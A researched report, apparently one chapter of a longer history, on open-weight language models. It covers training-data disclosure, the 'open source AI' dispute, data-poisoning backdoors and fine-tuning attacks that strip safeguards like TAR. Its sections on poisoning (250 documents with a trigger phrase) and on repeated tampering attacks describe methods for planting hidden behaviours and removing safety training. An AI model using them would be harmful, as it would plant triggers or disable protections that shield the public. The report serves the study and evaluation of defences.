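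However, a host does not always notice an attack. In 2023, OpenAI's checks flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Testing the finished model can also miss an attack. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included three secret words.

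## From 2024: what is lost when training data and code are withheld

Qi and colleagues knew about the secret trigger in their version of GPT-3.5 Turbo because they had written the training examples. People who download an open-weight model usually have not seen its training text, so they cannot search that text for a trigger. They also cannot rebuild the model or check whether its training text included pirated books or benchmark questions.

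### What the early developers disclosed

| Model | Description of the training text | Text published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Seven sources, with percentages | None |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | "Publicly available sources", none named | None |
| Falcon, 2023 | Six kinds of text, with percentages, and the filtering method | 600 billion tokens |
| Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Nothing in the paper | None |

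Touvron and colleagues took 67% of LLaMA's training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 15% from C4, a cleaned-up collection of web text. GitHub code, Wikipedia and books made up 4.5% each, scientific papers 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. Some of the books were out of copyright, and others came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books.

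Five months later, Meta described Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens only as a new mix of public data with nothing from its own products. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues add that they removed some sites with a lot of personal information and gave extra weight to the most factual sources, but they do not name the sites or the sources.

TII disclosed more about Falcon. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 84% of the training text came from the web and the rest from books, online conversations, code and technical writing. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) explain how they made RefinedWeb, the English web portion. They started from Common Crawl, blocked 4.6 million web domains, and removed spam, duplicates and pages in other languages, which left about a tenth of the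 original documents. They published 600 billion of RefinedWeb's roughly 5 trillion tokens.

The Mistral AI paper covers the model's architecture and benchmark scores but not its original training data. In dkgaraujo's Hugging Face discussion *Training data?*, the company said that the text came from the open web and that it could not share details "due to the highly competitive nature of the field".

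Developers of later models also withheld details of their training data. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Meta broke down Llama 3's data by subject (half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages) but not by source, and that Alibaba gave no proportions for Qwen 2.5.

### Rebuilding LLaMA's dataset

Together AI and several universities tried to recreate LLaMA's training text from Meta's description, and called the result RedPajama. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists the gaps they had to fill. Meta had used five snapshots of Common Crawl from 2017 to 2020 but did not say which. The team chose five from 2019 to 2023, so three were newer than any of Meta's. Meta had also not published the small program it used to keep web pages that resembled Wikipedia's references, so the team trained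 its own on 300,000 such pages and set a cut-off that left about as much text as Meta had. The team included Books3 at first, then took it down over copyright. The finished dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, compared with Meta's 1.4 trillion.

The team then trained a 7-billion-weight model on RedPajama, using 3,072 chips of a US government supercomputer. It scored 4.1 points below LLaMA's 7-billion-weight model on a standard set of benchmarks. The supercomputer's older chips did not support the number format developers now use for stable training, so the team had to make smaller adjustments to the weights during training. Weber and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the gap came from the data. With Meta's dataset, they could have ruled out the data as a cause.

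Outsiders can recover a little about the training text from the files that developers publish. A tokenizer's vocabulary grows by merging the most common pairs of characters, then the most common pairs of the resulting pieces, so the order of the merges reflects the text it was built from. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this order to estimate that 23.1% of the text behind LLaMA's tokenizer was books, about five times the share Meta reported for the model. According to the paper, Meta probably built the tokenizer from a different mix of text than it used to train the model. If so, the method works, but it describes the tokenizer's training text rather than the model's.

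### Checks that need the text itself

If a model can continue a passage from a novel word for word for several pages, the novel was almost certainly in its training text, but failing to do so shows very little, because models memorise only a small part of what they train on. The same is true of private information such as medical records. Someone with the dataset could search it for a title or a name. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary is too coarse to show whether a particular book or person's records were included. In StephanePop's *Model's Data Sources*, a user who wanted a Mistral model for an association asked the company whether the training text was rights-free and contained no GPT-4 output, having found no answer in Mistral's papers.

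Leaked test questions are a problem for anyone comparing models. Suppose a model would answer 60% of a test's questions correctly without having seen them, and 95% of those that were in its training text. If a fifth of the questions leaked, its score would be:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%

That is a bigger difference than the one between many rival models. For example, Mistral 7B's reported score of 60.1% on the academic exam MMLU was about five points above Meta's figure for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. This gap is not evidence that either model was trained on the questions. Meta searched Llama 2's training text for benchmark questions and published its analysis, but only Meta could repeat the search.

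Claims about filtering are also hard to verify. An outsider can test gpt-oss on the hazardous biology that OpenAI reported filtering out, but a good score could mean that the filter missed some documents or that the model worked out the answers from harmless ones. A bad score could mean only that the model is weak at biology. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often do not report how much text they removed, which makes it hard to compare filters or to work out why some succeed as safeguards and others do not.

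### Planted behaviours

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Someone can plant one by slipping documents into the training text, which is called poisoning. Much of that text comes from web pages that anyone can write.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text. They wanted the models to write normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish, so every poisoned document contained ordinary text followed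 by the trigger and then gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that text would have had to supply 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

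Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, but Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The result is less certain to carry over to the best current models. The largest model in the experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens, while Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

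Full disclosure makes a planted behaviour harder to hide but cannot rule one out. An investigator who already suspected a particular trigger could search the training text for it. Without a suspected trigger, they would be looking for 250 poisoned documents among roughly 155 million, assuming the others were the same length. A dishonest developer could also leave the poisoned documents out of the published copy. To detect this, someone would have to retrain the model from the published text and compare the two models.

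The original developer of an open-weight model could add a backdoor to it, and Casper and colleagues warn that anyone who fine-tunes and republishes the model could do so too.

### What the weights do allow

Many useful projects do not need the original data. Researchers made the medical models PMC-Llama and BioMistral by training Llama and Mistral models further on biomedical papers, without knowing exactly what data those models had been trained on. Weights also let researchers read and change the numbers inside a model as it runs, which is how they found that refusals depend so heavily on the first few tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that anyone can rerun an experiment on exactly the same model. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

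Questions about why a model behaves as it does are harder. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) examined whether language models had memorised outdated medical knowledge. Its information about each model's training data had to come from technical reports and official documentation, which gave no specifics for the Mistral model. A researcher can show that such a model repeats old advice, but cannot count how many old and new articles on the subject it was trained on.

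### The dispute over "open source AI"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the standard definition of open-source software. That definition requires developers to provide the source code in the form a programmer would use to change the program. OSI published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024, for which it had to decide whether training data is the equivalent of source code.

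The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". Developers must describe all the data, including any they cannot share, and say where others can get any that is public or for sale. The organization's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* adds that developers must share any data they legally can.

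OSI had volunteers test the definition on existing models. EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Falcon would probably have passed with a different licence, although TII had published only part of Falcon's training text. Meta rejected the definition immediately, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024).

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, thought the definition required too little. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (Kühn, 2024), he objected that the public cannot reproduce a model without its training data. He accused OSI of lowering the standard to avoid a definition that "no existing AI system could currently meet", and of thereby letting the companies that moved first decide what counted as open. The Free Software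 Foundation also requires all the training data. According to FOSS Force (2025), it accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical records and that using a model trained on them may be excusable, but it would still call the model nonfree.

OSI's best argument is that legal permission to train on a text often does not include permission to redistribute it. All Things Open explains that EU copyright exceptions, for instance, allow AI training on protected works but not their redistribution. A strict data requirement would therefore shut out models that anyone may use, change and share, just because their developers obeyed copyright or privacy law. One participant in *Training data access*, a discussion on OSI's forum, doubted that anybody could train a competitive language model entirely on text under free licences.

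Pythia and OLMo show that developers can publish the training text of a useful model. But most web text has no free licence, so a model like OLMo falls short of Kühn's ideal, in which all the data is public and free to reuse. He said he was not sure this was the only acceptable standard, and wanted OSI to publish recommendations until people understood the technology better. A commenter on *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* proposed a compromise that would require the datasets but accept text that people can read but not freely reuse.

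Debian is a volunteer project that distributes free software. Its *General Resolution* (2025) proposed that models without their original training data do not meet the project's guidelines. The proposer dropped it within weeks, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was not prepared to vote.

OSI's standard is reasonable for someone who wants to build a similar model, but it is too weak for most of the checks above. It accepts a description of the training data in place of the data itself, and finding a poisoned page or a leaked test question requires searching the data.

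### Why developers hold back

In July 2023 the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta for training LLaMA on their books. In their complaint in Kadrey v. Meta, they cited Meta's LLaMA paper, which had named Books3, as evidence. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 without naming any sources for its training data. Meta had presumably written most of the Llama 2 paper before the lawsuit, so the timing is weak evidence that the suit caused the omission, but the case showed other developers that a list of sources could be used against them in court.

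In June 2025 the judge ruled that Meta's training on the books was fair use, because the authors had not shown that it harmed the market for their work. He added that other authors with better evidence might well win. Secrecy about training data makes it harder to start a lawsuit, but a lawsuit can reveal what was withheld. By the time of the ruling, this one had revealed that Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries.

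Mistral gave competition as its reason for keeping its datasets private, and its help page says that doing so protects the company's intellectual property. This is plausible, because Almazrouei and colleagues found that better data improved Falcon's test scores, while their changes to the architecture mainly made the model cheaper to train and run. A rival who copied the data would therefore be copying the more valuable part. Snowflake and Salesforce both used the RedPajama dataset to train their own models.

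Developers also have to consider privacy. A web page with someone's address may be hard to find among billions of others, but republishing it in a dataset could make it easier to find and impossible to withdraw. Privacy better justifies withholding some of the text than refusing to name the sources, as Meta did with Llama 2.

### What a full release permits and costs

Souly and colleagues needed a fully open model for part of their poisoning study. Pythia's developers had published the training code, snapshots of the weights from throughout training, and the running averages that the training program keeps. The researchers could therefore resume training a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model from its halfway point with poisoned text added, something nobody outside Meta could have done with Llama 2.

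Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is a much stronger model that offers the same possibilities. Ai2 published the training text, about 6 trillion tokens, along with the code and snapshots. It also runs a tool that finds passages in the model's answers that match the training data word for word. A teacher who doubts an answer can see which web pages contain the same phrase, although a match does not prove that the answer came from there.

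Few university departments could afford to repeat the whole training run. Ai2 put the cost of training its 32-billion-weight reasoning model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. Most outsiders will therefore search the data or rerun small parts of the training. The datasets can also need a lot of storage. RedPajama takes up 3 TB, and its successor, RedPajama-V2, takes up 270 TB.

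A developer who plans to publish the training text also has to be more careful about what goes into it. The Swiss team behind Apertus left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied current opt-outs even to pages collected years earlier. A developer who keeps the dataset private has less reason to exclude such text, which may be part of why fully open models tend to be weaker.

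Publishing everything may also mean publishing hazardous text. RedPajama-V2 contains over 100 trillion tokens of mostly unfiltered web pages, and some of them are bound to be dangerous. Since the pages came from Common Crawl, which anyone can download, the extra danger is probably small. Openness and safety conflict more when a developer has filtered out hazardous text, such as instructions for growing dangerous viruses. To let outsiders check the filter, the developer would have to publish the documents it removed, or a program good enough to find them again. Either would save an attacker the work of sorting through the web. The developer could show the removed documents to a few trusted auditors instead, but everyone else would have to trust the auditors' findings.

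## 2024 to 2026: attempts to build safeguards that survive modification

A developer cannot keep an external filter attached to published weights, and ordinary refusals are easy to train away because they depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. Since 2024 researchers have tried two ways of building stronger safeguards into the weights. Some train a finished model so that later harmful fine-tuning fails. Others remove dangerous text from the training data so that the model never learns the information in it.

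Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the model's weights once using a batch of examples. Six steps were enough to remove most of Llama 2-Chat's refusals.

### Training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The researchers mainly wanted to restrict what a model knows about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. They first trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model so that text on any of these subjects produced random internal signals instead of useful ones, a kind of training called unlearning. Earlier unlearning methods worked well until someone fine-tuned the model again.

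TAR's second stage therefore rehearses the attack. The training program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and checks how much the copy has recovered. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times. In symbols, they looked for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × R(θ)

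The inner level of this objective is attack(θ), the weights of the copy after the simulated attacker has trained it. The outer level is the developer's choice of θ. T is a penalty that rises when the attacked copy makes confident predictions about the forbidden text, and E is the average over several kinds of attack. R is a penalty for damaging everything else the model can do. It is the model's prediction error on ordinary text plus the squared distance between its internal signals and those it had before this stage. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance, and were 4 and 1 for biosecurity.

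The exact calculation would trace the effect of each change to θ through all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible for a large model. TAR approximates this by calculating the best correction for the attacked copy and applying that correction to the original.

The choice of penalty mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success with a penalty that pushed the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens. By the end of training, this penalty blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

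The researchers tested TAR on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The original Llama 3 model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. With TAR it scored 28.1%, and it averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks. Models treated with four other unlearning methods averaged between 61% and 66% across the same attacks.

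TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model with TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary Llama 3 model.

### Running the same attack five times

In December 2024, another team led by Xiangyu Qi re-examined TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). They downloaded the protected model and reran three of the original attacks with the original code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random numbers the program uses, for instance to shuffle the training examples.

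The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues could reproduce these results, which fell within the range of their own runs. But for all three attacks, the best of the five runs scored above 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model.

An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If an attack works 30% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so a defence that usually holds in a single test will probably fail against repeated attempts. Averaging results over many kinds of attack also hides the ones that work, which an attacker can choose to use. In the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined, only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that needs relatively little computing power, and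 both largely broke the safeguard.

Qi and colleagues also worked out why some attacks failed. The protected model produced enormous gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which made the attacker's first few updates large enough to damage the model. Attacks that avoided this instability recovered the knowledge reliably. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their penalty to avoid a defence that worked only at the start of fine-tuning, but the finished model seems to have depended on one.

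TAR had not erased the knowledge from the model's weights. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on text unrelated to biological weapons, most of its score came back, which could not have happened if the knowledge were gone. They found the same with RepNoise, a defence meant to remove information about harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's ability to answer such requests. The knowledge in an earlier TAR model was even easier to bring out. That model scored 25% on the standard biosecurity test, but more than 45% when the testers put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read its written answers.

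TAR also made the model much worse at other things, as the table shows.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | With TAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |

Tamirisa and colleagues reported the drop in general knowledge, which they measured with MMLU, but not the collapse in mathematics, where the protected model often wrote nonsense. The model also wrote nonsense in reply to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it complied with other kinds of harmful requests more often than the original model did.

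The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later revision, which thanks Qi and several co-authors for discussions, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

If fine-tuning can easily uncover hidden knowledge, it may be better never to teach a model that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mainly from EleutherAI and AISI, tested this by training language models from scratch without text that might help someone make a biological weapon.

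Their filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searched every training document for key terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had collected from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, the rest could go to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary text.

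Because the word search handled most documents, the classifier needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training set. For another version, they applied the classifier to the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens and kept nearly half of them. Both filters removed a lot of harmless biology text because the team preferred losing good documents to missing bad ones.

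The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On the harder form of the biology test, in which a model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore hazardous knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals on harmful subjects.

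The difference is probably that an unlearned model still has the facts in its weights, where almost any training may uncover them, while an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology test, so a model can look knowledgeable without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Their evidence is still limited. The models were weak for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology test. They were also base models that answered short questions, and nobody measured whether they could help with laboratory work. The team designed and ran the attacks itself and acknowledges that other attacks might do better.

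### What filtering leaves open

A model that has never learned a subject can still answer questions about it using text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 biology questions, then gave the filtered models each question with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The models did well on this open-book test. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

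It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. Human experts are better than beginners at finding answers online, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a poor research assistant even with a search engine. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

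Filtering also works better for facts than for attitudes. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found the resulting models sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A model needs no rare facts to insult people or help with a scam, and it can pick up the willingness to do so from almost anywhere in its training data.

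The researchers also tried teaching models false biology. They had an AI model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The team guesses that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the tests.

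OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the training data for gpt-oss, then fine-tuned the model adversarially before release. Casper and colleagues cite the resulting paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), as evidence that the filtering was ineffective.

The difference could have several causes. OpenAI may have removed much less than the 8% of documents O'Brien and colleagues dropped, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell. Casper and colleagues think filtering out a whole scientific field works better than filtering out a narrow topic within it. A larger model may also learn more from the few hazardous documents a filter misses, or work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. If so, filtering would become harder as models improve. The success with a 6.9-billion-weight model therefore does not show that filtering would protect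 a frontier model.

Hacking may be harder to filter out of training data than biology, because people who attack computer systems and people who defend them need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem for filtering. A developer could leave out most of virology and still sell a useful coding assistant, but could not leave out computer security so easily.

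### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Each group of researchers had tested its defence with its own attacks and measure of harm, which made the results hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models. The models had up to 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model with defences added by other researchers, including TAR.

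The nine kinds of tampering included fine-tuning on harmless data, fine-tuning on harmful data, and interfering with a model's internal signals while it runs. For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues had a program try 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. This addresses the main weakness Qi and colleagues had found in earlier tests, which was that they tried too few variations.

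A scoring model rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. But a badly damaged model can comply with every request and still be useless. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the highest harm score, one attack cut the 8-billion-weight Qwen 3 model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam, from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its exam score, so a model that started at 45% had to keep at least 40.5%.

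Even with this limit, all 21 models had a worst-case harm score above 0.74. The undefended Llama 3 chat model reached 0.88. TAR lowered this by 0.12, the best result among the five defended versions, but it also cut the exam score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Anyone who broke TAR's defense would get a harmful model that was bad at most things, and would do better to start from Meta's undefended original.

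Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. Most made little difference against strong attacks. A defence called Booster did much better against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 steps and made only 2% of the training examples harmful. After the team tuned Booster's settings, it cut the Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. A business whose own data contains a few bad examples might well benefit from such a defence, since nobody there is trying to defeat it.

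These tests measured whether a model would answer harmful requests. They did not check whether the answers would work, and they did not include models trained on filtered data. The score of 0.74 is therefore evidence against defences like TAR, but not against the results of O'Brien and colleagues.

### Why the defences wear off

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, compared the designs of fifteen defences and argued that they share a flaw: each prepares the model for a limited attack, but the attacker decides after release how long to keep going.

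Some defences make a model's refusals stable under any small change to its weights or internal signals. Others scramble the internal signals that harmful text produces. TAR and several others simulate a short attack and train the model to resist it. A few link harmful behaviour to general ability, so that training the model to be harmful also damages that ability. All of these defences are built into the weights before publication, and nothing maintains them afterwards.

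Suppose a developer makes refusals survive any change to the weights up to size 1, and each step of an attack moves the weights by 0.002 in roughly the same direction. The attacker passes that limit after about 500 steps. To double the limit, the developer has to protect the whole model in advance without damaging its other abilities, but the attacker only has to leave the program running for another 500 steps.

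Zloczower and colleagues tested this prediction with six defences, though not TAR, on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful questions and answers, and measured it at 21 points during training. They repeated this with larger and smaller updates, for 72 runs in total. They kept everything else about the attack fixed, so only the longer training could explain a defence failing later in a run.

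All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37, with increases ranging from 0.02 to 0.52. After three passes through the data with the largest updates, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model scored 0.528, so the defences had made almost no difference. The attack did not always make the model less capable. A version of Llama 2 protected by a defence called Vaccine rose from 0.01 to 0.39 in harmfulness while its score on general tests improved.

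One defence, a method called VAA, held when applied to Zephyr, a model derived from Mistral 7B, whose harmfulness score never rose above 0.07. But even before the attack, the protected model's general ability was about a third lower than the undefended model's. VAA did worse on Qwen 3, where harmfulness rose and general ability fell by almost half. An attacker might not want a model weakened this much, which would make the defence a partial success.

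Each of the study's runs used a single random seed and the same dataset, and VAA might also have failed on Zephyr if the attack had continued. But the study supports changing how developers test defences, because scores taken only before and after an attack can miss the point at which protection fails. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, therefore tracks a model's safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning.

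### Several hundred steps

Casper and colleagues noted in a March 2026 review that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that independent testers had confirmed resistance to only "several hundred steps". Models with longer-lasting defences tended to lose much of their knowledge and fluency.

The evidence since then mostly fits. In most of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, which took 1,125 steps. In independent tests, VAA on Zephyr lasted all 3,375 steps, but it came with the loss of ability that Casper and colleagues describe. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering lasted much longer, 10,000 steps, and it does not seem to cause this loss. However, that result comes from the team that built the defence, and Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers.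 TAR also looked strong until another team tested it. There is a better explanation for why filtering should last, so it may fare better, but the 10,000-step figure should carry less weight until outsiders have attacked the filtered models as hard as they attacked TAR.

The number of steps is also a crude measure of a defence's durability, because batch sizes differ. The attacks on TAR used 32 or 64 examples per step, while Zloczower and colleagues used eight. A thousand steps of 64 examples use 64,000 examples, more than twice the 27,000 used in 3,375 steps of eight. A defence can therefore appear three times as durable as another just because its testers used smaller batches.

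### What the steps cost

Money is a better measure of the burden a safeguard places on an attacker. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. "Minutes" looks too low for the longest attacks, since O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. But at the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 used to price Olmo 3, those 34 chip-hours would cost only $68. An opinion piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost of the 10,000 steps at about $200.

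O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 training steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, but they think good training data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless. An attacker who wanted to teach a filtered model real weapons knowledge might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find an expert willing to help. Nobody has measured how good the data would need to be, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether data is a meaningful barrier.

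This obstacle protects filtered models much more than it protects models that rely on refusals or unlearning. Qi and colleagues needed only unrelated text to recover what TAR had hidden.

The forum post also considers how long any barrier would last. It cites estimates from Epoch AI that chips deliver about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three. Together these make a given result about 4.2 times cheaper each year. To keep the cost of breaking a safeguard above a budget *B* for *t* years, its cost today must be at least

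*B* × (yearly fall in cost)ᵗ

For a budget of $10,000 and three years, this comes to about $27,000 if only chips improve, and about $740,000 if methods improve too. These figures are more than 100 times and 3,700 times the estimated $200, respectively. The larger one is probably too pessimistic here, because the estimate for better methods is for training a new model from scratch, and those savings may not carry over to fine-tuning an old one.

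But cheaper training limits what any safeguard can achieve. Once someone can train an equivalent model without safeguards for less than it costs to break the protected one, further tamper resistance adds no protection. The post's example is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences for roughly $10 million. If costs fell by a factor of 4.2 a year, training a similar model would cost less than $100,000 within about four years. Fine-tuning is also coming to require less skill, since an AI agent can do much of the engineering.

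It is also uncertain whether larger models would take more compute to break. Each training step takes more compute on a larger model, but larger models learn from fewer examples, so an attacker may need fewer steps. The post identified no published measurements for any safeguard.

### The case for raising the cost anyway

A safeguard can be useful without stopping every attacker. Qi and colleagues compare tamper resistance to safe ratings, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. They ask developers to make similarly limited claims, and they concede that TAR and RepNoise may still make attacks harder for some attackers. Casper and colleagues also think the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome, because enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard.

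Some people will give up at a small obstacle. A teenager curious about poisons may try a few prompts and lose interest, and a filtered model would have little information to provide even if they got past its refusals. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents will not accidentally restore what the filter removed. A safeguard that lasts a year or two could also give governments and laboratories time to prepare other defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

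The argument is weaker when one person's work can serve many others. If somebody spends $50,000 restoring a filtered model's knowledge and uploads the result, others can download it for free. The barrier then depends on whether anyone with the money and skill wants to share the model, and on how quickly hosts remove the file.

Whether an added expense deters an attacker also depends on the attacker's other costs. The forum post argues that a group able to produce a biological weapon in a laboratory is unlikely to be put off by another $10,000. The cost of the laboratory may stop people who can't afford that much, whatever information they get from the model. For scams and harassment the other costs are low, so a modest barrier might deter more people. But those uses need no rare knowledge that a developer could filter out, so the only safeguard left is refusals, which are the cheapest to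 remove by tampering.

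## 2024 to 2026: whether publishing a model's weights adds to the danger

People can cheaply remove the safeguards from most open-weight models. How much this matters depends on a release's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. Sayash Kapoor, one of the computer scientists who had doubted the predictions of LLaMA spam, worked with Rishi Bommasani and other colleagues on a way to estimate this risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* set out their method in February 2024.

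### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

The table applies the framework's six steps to one of the paper's examples, attackers who use a model to find bugs in software.

| Step | What to work out | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Criminals search other people's software for bugs |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models | Attackers already have automatic bug-finding programs |
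| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Companies run such programs too, and pay outsiders who report bugs |
| 4. Marginal risk | Whether there is evidence that open models make it worse | None that the researchers knew of in early 2024 |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether defenders can cope with the added risk | They can check their own code with the same models |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could turn out to be wrong | Later models may help attackers more than defenders |

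Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this case. They concluded the opposite about fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce and good defences were hard to find.

They also examined earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, and found the research too incomplete to show how much risk open models added. Some studies of biological weapons, for example, had shown that a language model could supply facts about dangerous viruses, but had not compared the model with a web search.

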